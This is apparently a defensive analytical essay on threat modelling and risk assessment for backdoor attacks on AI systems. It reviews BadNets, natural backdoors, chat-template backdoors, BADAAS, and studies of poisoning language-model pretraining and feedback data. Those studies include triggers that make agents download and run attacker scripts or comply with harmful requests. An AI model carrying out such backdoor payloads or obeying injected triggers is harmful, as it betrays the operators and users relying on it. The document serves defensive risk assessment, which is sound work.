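# Threat modelling and risk assessment for backdoor attacks on AI systems in security-critical use

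## What a backdoor is, and what threat models and risk assessments do

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only when the input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt, or a condition such as the year. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload, for instance a wrong label, insecure code or a harmful command to another program. On all other input the model works as its owner expects. This matters as much as the trigger and the payload, because a model that misbehaved in general would be unlikely to be deployed. Some writers call a backdoor a "trojan".

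The problem arises largely because few organisations build their models from scratch. They train on data that strangers wrote, download weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from public repositories, or pay another company to do the work. Each of these gives outsiders a chance to influence how the model behaves.

### The stop sign and the Post-it note

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined what behaviour a dishonest trainer could hide in an image-recognition network. Training such a network then took weeks on many processors, so users often outsourced the work to a cloud provider or adapted a network they had downloaded. The test system found road signs in photographs taken from a car and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training images, pasted a picture the size of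 a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the original and altered images together. Changing training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants is called poisoning.

Gu and colleagues built three such networks, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers. The networks classified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The share of triggered inputs that produce the payload is called the attack success rate. On unaltered signs, the networks' average accuracy was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This test used only one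 photograph, and no vehicle acted on the result.

Why would a buyer not notice? In the paper's threat model the user specifies the design of the network, *F*, and the trainer returns the weights, Θ′. The user measures accuracy on a private validation set and accepts the network if

accuracy(*F*<sub>Θ′</sub>, *D*<sub>valid</sub>) ≥ *a*\*,

where *a*\* is the level the user demands. Now let *P*(*x*) equal 1 when input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants wrong answers only where *P*(*x*) = 1. If the validation set holds no such input, the accuracy figure carries no information about them, and a larger set of the same kind only adds more signs without stickers. An experiment with handwritten digits makes the point more starkly. There the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every normal image, and the poisoned networks' error on clean digits was at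 most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's. Reading the code would not have helped either, since the user had chosen the design and the backdoor lay entirely in the weights.

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of them, compared with 88.3 per cent for the clean network. Comparing the two networks class by class would reveal the gap, but a buyer who has outsourced the training rarely has a clean network to compare against.

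The backdoor also survived retraining in a weaker form. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned American network and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a download would. The retrained network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of one retrained from an unpoisoned American network. With the trigger present, the scores fell to 61.6 and 70.2 per cent respectively. The trigger still reduced accuracy, but it no longer controlled which wrong label the network gave. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by twenty before release lowered the poisoned network's score to 45.1 per cent with the trigger and 68.3 per cent without it.

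### Attacks that resemble backdoors

A backdoor attacker needs two kinds of access, while most related attacks require only one. Implantation access is the ability to change something that shapes the model, and activation access is the ability to get the trigger into the model's input once it is in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that, among attacks on models that classify or predict, only backdoors require control of both training and testing data. "Training data" is a little narrow, since the same taxonomy allows for attackers who alter the training code or the weights directly.

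An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has adjusted until a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for an input that fools the model, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses a trigger and trains the model to respond to it.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to make the model bad at everything, and needs no access afterwards. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers fed a spam filter junk mail padded with words from legitimate mail, so that it began to reject legitimate messages. Standard performance measures usually expose this kind of attack because the damage is large and general. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few items chosen in advance. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh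 and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, gives the example of someone submitting a piece of antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to block it. An accuracy test may well miss targeted poisoning, as it may miss a backdoor. But in targeted poisoning the attacker has to choose the items before training, whereas an attacker with a backdoor trigger can add it to new inputs for as long as the model is in service.

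Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text. An attacker writes a command into a web page or an email, and the model may obey it when it reads the text. Replacing the weights with a known clean copy would remove a backdoor in the weights, but it would not fix prompt injection, because that weakness lies in how the application feeds text to the model. An injected command also has to state in some form what the attacker wants, whereas a backdoor trigger can be a meaningless string.

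A model file can also contain ordinary malware, which runs on the computer that opens the file. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, note that attackers have already placed such files in a model repository. These files did not rely on a hidden trigger, and the model inside may answer every question properly. A scan for executable code can find this malware, but it cannot find a backdoor stored in ordinary-looking model weights.

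### When nobody planted it

A backdoor is hardest to distinguish from a weakness that arose by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 weaknesses that work like backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture sent 93.82 per cent of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90 per cent of the test reviews.

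Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs; adding the trigger produces the wrong label that the attacker intends; the same trigger works on most of the victim's inputs; and a person would still classify a triggered input correctly, even if the trigger is visible. The last two properties distinguish these vulnerabilities from most adversarial examples, which attackers tailor to each input and make too faint to see. The definition covers both accidental and planted vulnerabilities. It is clearer to reserve "backdoor" for the planted kind and call the accidental kind a "natural backdoor". Reese and colleagues are stricter and mostly write "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

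That intent is hard to detect from the finished network alone. Reese and colleagues met this problem throughout TrojAI, a research programme on detecting and removing backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. A network that consistently misreads one category of input may contain a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. The programme's test team therefore made its benchmark models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that planted behaviour would stand out. Models bought on the market do not come with this preparation, and even with it, detectors still raised false alarms, often over ordinary mistakes by the model.

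In one of the programme's own experiments, the time of day a photograph was taken acted as an accidental trigger. The team adapted an image model to label satellite photographs, and its performance on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. The team tried many time windows and reported the largest effect, so the difference may be overstated. NIST also cites a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

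An adversary can exploit either a planted or a natural backdoor, though for a natural one Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the model to search. The difference matters more for what the defender does next, because a planted backdoor means that somebody had implantation access, and it casts doubt on everything else from the same source. Determining which kind it is may require evidence from outside the model about its provenance, meaning where it came from and who worked on it.

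### Where a model changes hands

An artefact is anything that goes into the finished system, such as a dataset, a set of weights, a training script or a prompt template. A trust boundary is a point where an artefact passes from one party's control to another's. The table covers a language model from raw data to daily use.

| Stage | What happens | What crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A developer gathers text, images or logs, much of it from the public web | Material from websites, data vendors and users comes in |
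| Pretraining | The developer trains a base model, which others will adapt or deploy | Weights go out for download, or customers reach the model through a hosted service |
| Post-training | The developer or a customer trains it further on sample answers and human preferences | Labelled examples come in from contractors; adapted models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) go out |
| Conversion and packaging | An engineer or a volunteer compresses the weights, changes the file format and adds a prompt template | The repackaged file reaches the operator, often through a public repository |
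| Deployment | The operator connects the model to users, documents and tools | Outside inputs reach the model, and its outputs reach other systems |
| Updates | The operator retrains the model or installs a new version | Fresh data and files come in by any of the routes above |

NIST notes that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, though one company can do all of this. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may pass through several unknown parties between its developer and its operator.

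Older security reviews tended to draw the boundary around the organisation's own servers. Marshall and colleagues extend it and tell reviewers to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised. In their example, a company collects oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. Intruders break into the site and, although the supplier is honest, the company receives false figures over the same connection that carried the true ones.

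The last row of the table is easy to forget. Attackers have poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. NIST notes that all three attacks came after release and relied on the system continuing to learn from new input. Although none of them involved a trigger, they show that a check at launch covers the model only until its next update.

### Two questions about the same attack

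A threat model describes who could do what to a system, through which access, and to what end. According to *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, most current methods follow four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, what the team will do in response, and whether that work was good enough. A risk assessment estimates how likely each possible attack is and how much harm it would do, and decides which to deal with first. NIST's glossary describes risk assessment as identifying, estimating and prioritising risks, and NIST defines risk by a threat's impact and likelihood.

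Official usage does not separate threat modelling from risk assessment. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* calls it "a form of risk assessment". *Threat Model Thursday*, a 2020 Shostack + Friends Blog review of a list of 78 machine-learning risks, also finds little value in a fight over "threat vs risk". Yet the same review criticizes the list for mixing things attackers could do, things that could go wrong, and their effects, such as legal trouble. Such different items are hard to rank against each other, which is a good practical reason to describe the attack first and score it afterwards.

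The stop sign example shows what a threat model and a risk assessment each contribute. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is the hired trainer, who may alter the data, the training settings or the weights but not the network's design, and who never sees the validation set. The attacker wants the network to misread marked signs. Someone must then put a sticker on a real sign, which takes no special access. To decide whether to spend money on the problem, a car maker also needs a risk assessment. It needs to know how likely the contractor, or an intruder in the contractor's systems, is to try the attack, whether the car relies on the camera alone, and what else the same attacker could do with less effort. Someone who wants cars to run through one junction can steal the sign, but a backdoor becomes attractive to an attacker who wants the failure at many junctions or at a moment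 they choose.

Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "important", whatever the product. These generic ratings reflect how severe an attack would be in a typical case. They don't replace a risk assessment, which must also estimate how likely an attack is in the particular case.

### What makes a deployment security-critical

A deployment is security-critical when an adversary gains from its failure and the failure does serious harm or is hard to reverse. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which an attacker can evade by hiding the trigger in network traffic. The intruder benefits immediately, and the victim cannot recall stolen files. The film-review model that errs on the word "tomatoes" does not qualify. A studio might want to skew its scores, but the errors would do little harm and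 anyone who noticed them could correct them quickly. A flood-warning model usually does not qualify either, because a missed flood can kill people but seldom benefits an adversary. Ordinary reliability engineering suits that model better, unless a hostile state becomes interested in attacking it.

The label "security-critical" therefore applies to a use of a model rather than to the model itself. The same open-weight model can draft a newsletter in one office and approve requests for system access in another. Coding assistants are harder to classify because how reversible their failures are depends on how soon someone notices them. A programmer can delete an insecure suggestion in seconds, but once it has shipped in a product that thousands of customers have installed, repair takes months. People tend to notice a backdoor's failures late because the attacker decides when they begin.

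## Which distinctions in a taxonomy change a risk decision

Researchers classify backdoor attacks in too many ways for an assessor to use every distinction, for instance by where the attacker tampers, what the trigger looks like or how much the attacker knows. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on image models along five axes: three stages of attack, four types of trigger, two ways of labelling poisoned images, four ways of encoding the backdoor in the model, and five kinds of task. Together these give 480 combinations. Many make no sense, since an attacker who edits the weights directly has no labels to falsify, for example, but the rest are still too many to assess one at a time.

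A distinction matters to a risk assessment if moving an attack on the system to a neighbouring category, with everything else about it fixed, would change the assessor's estimate of likelihood or impact, or their choice of control. If it would not, the assessor can leave the distinction out, even though it may matter to research. The answer can differ between deployments. For example, whether poisoned images carry false labels matters much more to a company that buys labelled images and checks the labels by hand than to one that checks nothing, because the check will catch only the images with false labels.

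### Where the attacker tampers

Reese and colleagues divide backdoors by how they get into the model: through poisoned training data, direct changes to the weights, or the network's architecture. This distinction clearly changes risk decisions. An operator worried about poisoned data vets its sources and looks for odd examples, but neither step would reveal a later change to the weights. To detect that, the operator needs to compare the weights with a trusted copy.

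Three categories are too few, though. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studies agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), describes two attackers who poison training data to get the same result. One poses as a data provider and supplies recorded examples of an agent at work. The other has no access to the recordings and instead alters the environment in which the developer makes them. Vetting data suppliers helps against the first attacker but not the second.

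Some attacks fall outside all three categories, including several that Reese and colleagues themselves describe. In BadChain, the attacker adds a malicious reasoning step to the worked examples in a prompt, without changing the training data or the model. Other attackers write false records into an agent's long-term memory, or hide instructions in the configuration files that guide a coding assistant. Two further papers present backdoors that inspecting the model's weights would not reveal. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) uses the template that arranges a conversation into text for the model, and *DiffusionHijack* (2026) uses the random number generator that an image-making model relies on.

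The scheme of Abbasi and colleagues has a category for attacks at the time of use, but it mixes planting a backdoor with triggering it. They place one attack, in which a generator makes a different trigger for each image, under both training-time poisoning and inference-time injection. Both placements are fair because the attacker has to do both. A risk assessment needs to assess each step separately, since different people may have the access each one requires.

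Other schemes follow the development process. STRIDE-AI starts from the assets. The assessor works out how each dataset, model or other information asset could fail, then maps the failures to STRIDE, an older Microsoft list of six threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). In *ADMIn*, Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss start from the attacks, which they group by target (datasets, models or inputs) and match to the stages of development. They think an asset-centred method suits developers and vendors, but may not suit organisations that only use the software. This is partly right, because a buyer rarely sees the vendor's intermediate datasets. But a buyer can still list what it receives, and that list is the natural place to start when assessing backdoors.

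The STRIDE labels are less useful for choosing controls. Kumar and colleagues class both data poisoning and model poisoning as tampering, even though the two attacks need different controls.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies the attacker as well as the attack. It distinguishes three goals for attacks on predictive models: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. For generative models it adds misuse. The attacker's goal affects the impact but has little effect on which control to use. For example, the index lists model poisoning under three codes, as a threat to availability, to integrity and to the supply chain, and the same check on the weights file could catch all three.

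An attacker's goal is also hard to know in advance, but assessors can more easily establish what the system would let an attacker do. For example, someone who wants to steal documents gains nothing from a backdoor in a model that cannot open any.

Classifying attacks by the attacker's capabilities changes both the likelihood estimate and the choice of controls. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs and of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which records whether the attacker can set the labels on poisoned examples. Their entry on source code mentions that an attacker might modify the random number generator. A classification by access therefore covered *DiffusionHijack* a year before the paper appeared, while a classification by data, weights and architecture did not.

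The attacker's knowledge of the system seldom changes a decision about backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by this knowledge, from those who know everything to those who know almost nothing. But a contractor who trained the model knows it completely, and anyone can inspect an open-weight model. The attackers in *Malice in Agentland* need to know only what the agent observes and which actions it can take, so keeping the weights secret would not stop them.

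### Lists of techniques and threats

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit still updates, catalogues what adversaries do to AI systems. It has sixteen tactics, such as gaining initial access or keeping a foothold, with specific techniques under them. A backdoor attack is a chain of several entries. *Poison Training Data* covers planting the backdoor, lists supply-chain compromise as one way to introduce the poisoned data, and refers to a separate technique for inserting the trigger later. Separating planting from triggering is useful to an assessor. *Poison AI Model*, however, puts editing the weights and training on poisoned data into one technique. An assessor has to split that entry because the two methods require different access and different controls.

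ATLAS also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which helps in estimating likelihood. The label describes the technique in general, so an operator cannot use it to judge whether anyone has a reason to use that technique against a particular system.

Two other lists link threats directly to controls. Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats and give most of them a severity and mitigations. They rate both a poisoned model in a public repository and a dishonest training contractor as "critical", but recommend different mitigations. These are to depend on fewer outside models and authenticate the connections to them in the case of the poisoned model, and to train sensitive models in-house in the case of the contractor. Cisco (2025) sorts supply-chain threats into 22 types and links each to a severity, a mitigation, warning signs and the relevant file types, which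 a security team can use to decide what to scan.

### Why the look of the trigger seldom matters

Papers on backdoors discuss the trigger's appearance at length. The yellow square, the bomb and the flower in the stop-sign experiment worked about equally well, and a car maker would treat them identically. The best reason to consider appearance is that it can affect detection. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many tools that reconstruct a trigger from the model work when the attacker reuses the same patch, but work poorly when the trigger varies with the input. Reese and colleagues tested triggers that tint a whole picture, as a photo filter does, which are harder to find with detectors that search for a compact patch.

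A trigger's appearance can change which detector an owner buys. But the owner can't learn it by examining the system, the way it can learn who has permission to change a dataset. The attacker chooses the trigger, perhaps after reading about the detectors, so a prudent owner assumes the detector will handle it badly. Appearance becomes much more useful once someone has found a trigger and wants to search old inputs for it.

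It is better to ask what access a trigger requires than what it looks like, although the two sometimes go together. A pedestrian can put a sticker on a road sign, but a faint change to the frequencies that make up a digital image usually requires access to the file after the camera has produced it. Fewer people can set off a backdoor that uses the frequency change, so the likelihood is lower. A printed flower and a printed bomb look quite different but require the same access.

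How the model encodes the backdoor, whether in a few neurons or across many layers, does not change the risk decision for most owners, because they cannot tell which it is. It matters to a specialist trying to remove the backdoor. Leaving out trigger type and encoding reduces the 480 combinations to 30. An earlier list in the same survey also includes the defender's access, meaning whether the defender can inspect the training data, the weights or only the model's answers. Access affects which controls are possible, but it is a fact about the owner and belongs in the description of the deployment.

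### Five questions for the system owner

The distinctions that pass can be put as questions that an owner is able to answer.

| Axis | Question to ask the system owner | Risk term it feeds | Control it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact touched | Which datasets, weights, code, templates and settings shape the system's output, and which came from outside? | Likelihood that a backdoor gets in | An inventory, with a suitable integrity check for each artefact |
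| Access needed to plant | Who could change each artefact without anyone else noticing? | Likelihood that a backdoor gets in | Tighter write permissions, review by a second person, a different supplier |
| Delivery of the trigger | Whose text, images or files reach the model, and in what form? | Likelihood that someone sets it off | Limits on who can submit inputs and on what the model accepts |
| Payload the deployment permits | What can the model's output cause before a person or another system checks it? | Impact | Fewer permissions, human approval, an independent second source |
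| Persistence | Which later steps would replace or retrain the affected artefact, and has anyone shown that they remove a backdoor? | Likelihood over the system's life, and impact if the backdoor stays active for longer | Rebuilding from a clean copy, fresh checks after each update |

The answers are verbal, and scoring methods such as FRAME, which rates attacks on machine learning, can turn them into numbers.

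The second row is easy to get wrong. Kumar and colleagues argue that attacks on the model are less likely because they usually require full access to its algorithms. That is reasonable for a model that a company trains and keeps on its own servers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. The attacker has full access from the start, and the remaining obstacle is persuading someone to use the altered copy.

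The payload row covers how widely a backdoor acts as well as what it does. In the object-detection models that Reese and colleagues built, a trigger could make the model miss an object, detect one that was not there, or misplace or mislabel one, and could affect a single object or every object of the same class. Their classifiers also included "class-conditional" triggers, which work only on inputs of one class, and "global" triggers, which work on any input. The same physical trigger can therefore differ in impact. If it were a pair of glasses used on a door with face recognition, a global trigger might admit anyone who wore them, while a class-conditional trigger might work for only one person.

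A backdoor's persistence determines whether retraining counts as a control. In the Swedish-sign experiment, a backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. Reese and colleagues also describe an experiment in which attackers poisoned 0.1 per cent of language models' pretraining data, aiming for four different payloads. Three measurably survived later safety training, while the fourth, which was meant to make the model ignore its safety rules, did not persist as strongly. An owner therefore cannot assume that a routine update will remove a backdoor, or that all payloads will persist equally.

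### Two attacks in the table

The stop-sign attack and the chat-template attack show how the answers lead to different decisions. In the stop-sign attack, a hired trainer plants the backdoor through the images and weights, anyone with a sticker can trigger it, and retraining weakens it but doesn't remove it. The harm from a misread sign depends on whether the car also uses a map. The car maker should therefore vet whoever trains the network and make sure the car never relies on a single camera reading to decide whether to stop.

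A chat template is a short piece of code that combines the user's messages with the operator's instructions before the model reads them. GGUF, a common format for open-weight models, can carry the template in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the attacker downloads such a file, replaces the template with a backdoored one and publishes the altered file. The attacker only needs to be able to publish the file where the victim will download it, and needs no access to the training data, the weights or the victim's servers.

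Suppose a company builds an assistant on this file and lets it read incoming email and send replies. Anyone who can email the company may be able to deliver the trigger, and the payload could include sending documents to a stranger. The attacker need not have targeted the company, because every application built on the file inherits the backdoor. Replacing the template with the original developer's version would remove the backdoor completely in a few minutes, whereas retraining the weights would have no effect on it if the engineers kept the template. The company's first control should therefore be a comparison of the whole file with the developer's release, because a scan of the weights would not detect this backdoor.

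### Does a taxonomy make threat modelling more complete?

The usual reason for starting from a taxonomy is that it prevents omissions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An assessor cannot rank or control a threat that nobody has listed.
2. People who list threats from memory leave some out, especially unfamiliar ones.
3. A taxonomy drawn from the research literature covers most of the attacks that researchers know about.
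4. People who check every category against every part of a system will consider attacks that they would otherwise have missed.
5. So a list made with a taxonomy has fewer gaps than one made without.

The first premise is hard to dispute. On the second premise, Kumar and colleagues say practitioners rely on vendors' information or "random threat enumeration". This claim is plausible, but they do not measure it. The third premise is true only for a time. Vassilev and colleagues call their own terminology a starting point and do not claim it is exhaustive, and the attacks outside the TrojAI categories show how quickly gaps can open.

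The fourth premise depends on the people doing the checking. Kumar and colleagues tried their method with the developers of two systems, an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals from photographs and a tool that finds potholes. They took a standard diagram of AI development, removed the steps each project had not used, allowed for missing steps to be added, and checked the result against their list of attacks. For the app, this showed that an intruder could poison the data through a generally trusted repository. The pothole tool's developers agreed that someone could intercept data on its way to or from the model, but they set the threat aside without evidence because they trusted their cloud provider.

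For both systems, the exercise concluded that an adversary could poison the model with access to some parts of the development process. An assessor would next need to know which parts, and who has that access. Nobody modelled the same two systems without the taxonomy, so the exercise cannot show that it found more threats than an experienced team would have found unaided. The argument makes a good case that a taxonomy produces a more complete list, but not that the list is complete. It also does not show which items on the list deserve money, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because that depends on the use.

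### An attack that touches nothing: BADAAS

Categories drawn from past attacks may hide new ones, and an assessor who has filled in every row may feel safer than one with no list. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) provides a good test of this objection with BADAAS ("Backdoor-as-a-Service"), an attack on image classifiers. The attacker cannot alter the training, see inside the model or watch other people use it. They can only submit images and read the answers, yet they make the model perform a second task that its owner never intended.

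The attacker does this with a wrapper, a program between the attacker and the model that changes each image before submission and reinterprets the model's answer. To find a suitable change, BADAAS generates 32 random masks that each divide the image into regions and alter their brightness, colour or shape. It tries the masks on sample images, keeps and recombines those that best separate the attacker's two classes, and repeats this for hundreds of generations.

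Cerreta and Costa first attacked a handwritten-digit classifier, making it distinguish the letter A from the letter B. The wrapper read "4" as A and "8" as B, and was right on 96.5 per cent of 2,000 new samples. This task was fairly easy, since a 4 looks rather like an A and an 8 like a B. They then used the two outputs of FalconsAI, a filter for sexual or violent images, to sort photographs of faces. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best single mask distinguished black from white faces with 86 per cent accuracy, but reached only 65 per cent for age and 66 per cent for gender.

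BADAAS is closest to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker finds a change to the input that makes a model do a different job. Cerreta and Costa separate the two because reprogramming typically requires more access to the model and adds a dense pattern of pixels, while BADAAS uses simpler masks and exploits existing biases. Nobody plants a backdoor in the model, and Cerreta and Costa say the method activates a function already latent there. It is not quite a natural backdoor either, because the mask does not push most inputs towards one wrong label. The harm also differs from that in the stop sign example, because other users still get correct answers. The owner unknowingly provides computing power for something like sorting people by ethnicity, and may get the blame.

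The objection holds for the TrojAI categories, since BADAAS changes no data, weights or architecture. It is weaker against older and broader lists. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues already had an entry called "Neural Net Reprogramming", and told reviewers to ask whether a third party could "build a façade around your model to re-purpose it". Someone who looked only under "backdoor" would have missed both the entry and the question.

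The five questions also have usable answers here. The attacker alters no artefact and needs no access to plant anything. Delivery requires only an account, the payload is whatever second task the model's answers can support, and retraining would probably force the attacker to search again. These answers favour controls on queries. Cerreta and Costa estimate that finding one mask for the image filter takes up to about 26 million queries, which they ran on their own computer in roughly five hours. Against a hosted service that allowed ten queries a second, the same search would take about a month, and many of the queries would resemble one another. Their tool also uses maps of the image regions that matter most to the classifier. The standard way of making these maps requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider would have to approximate them.

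Cerreta and Costa's conclusion that defenders cannot currently counter the attack effectively goes further than their evidence. They tested small shifts, blurring, compression and brightness changes, none of which lowered accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points. But they did not test query monitoring or per-account limits, which they expect would raise the attacker's costs.

The five questions also come from known attacks, so they could also fail on new ones. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that flip a single bit in the memory of a running machine. An inventory of files would not cover these, so the first question asks about everything that shapes the output. When a new attack appears, the owner can check it against the table to see whether any answer changes. For example, BADAAS is a reason to set a query limit on a face or image classifier sold through a public interface, but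 it changes nothing for a road-sign network that only the car's own camera can reach.

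## Attackers who can reach the training data

More people can usually change the training data than any other artefact. They hold four positions between them, and an attacker in one position may not have the access that the others give.

| Position | Who plausibly holds it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the open web | Anyone with a website or a comment account, including spammers, propagandists and activists | A crawler has to collect the text, and the developer's filters have to keep it |
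| Contributing to or labelling a curated dataset | Volunteer editors, data vendors, hired labellers, or an intruder using one of their accounts | Reviewers may check the work and can often trace it to an account |
| Supplying fine-tuning examples or preference ratings | Contractors who write sample answers, people who upload public datasets, users whose feedback the developer collects | The sets are small enough for the developer to inspect |
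| Shaping the environment where an agent's training records are collected | Owners of the websites and tools that the agent visits, and anyone who can post there | The agent has to visit, do what the attacker wants, and produce a record that passes quality checks |

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes real activists who oppose AI and hope to spoil the data that models learn from. The contractor in the stop-sign example controlled all of the training data, but people in these four positions control only some of it. A threat model therefore has to include an estimate of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

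### A share of the data or a number of documents

Suppose an attack works only if poisoned text makes up a fixed share *s* of the corpus. If the corpus has *N* tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and each poisoned document has *L* tokens, the attacker must place

*n* = *sN* / *L*

documents, and *n* grows with the corpus. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents *k*, then *n* = *k* however large the corpus is. Under the fixed-share rule, a developer who trains on more text becomes harder to poison. Under the fixed-number rule the extra text gives no protection, and it may help the attacker, because a developer who gathers more of the web is more likely to pick up the poisoned pages.

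Earlier work usually reported the poisoned share of the training data. In the four-payload experiment mentioned above, from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that this experiment trained models of every size on the same amount of text. That made 0.1 per cent the same number of documents for every model, so the experiment could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

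In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the preference ratings that developers use to train a reward model, which then scores the main model's answers during further training. The backdoor made the main model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues, studies of poisoning after pretraining often gave only the ratio of poisoned data, and none of those they reviewed examined how attack success changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

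### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran an experiment to distinguish the two rules. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

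Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a gibberish payload of several hundred randomly chosen tokens. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers tested the models on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what the models wrote next, which is roughly how improbable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

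A second experiment used a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the amount an attacker would need if the attack required a fixed 0.1 per cent of the training data.

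| Size of corpus | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 260 billion tokens (the 13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |
| 10 trillion tokens (an illustration) | about 6 million | 0.000004 per cent |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the fixed-share rule overstates the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. The last row extrapolates well beyond what the study tested.

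The experiment is good evidence that an attacker does not need to poison a fixed share of the training data, but its payload was very simple, since producing gibberish takes no judgement. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves, so the study does not show how hard it is for an outsider to insert 250 documents.

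### A harder payload

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload in fully trained agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time.

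In the largest model, with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a folder path containing a company's name, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a string of rare characters. This measure is more lenient than an ordinary attack success rate, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this is justified because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

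The way the poisoned text was written also made a large difference. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. With the folder path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 3.2 per cent of prompts using the sample conversations and 92.7 per cent using the prose. A filter that looks for text resembling a chat is therefore likely to miss these more effective documents.

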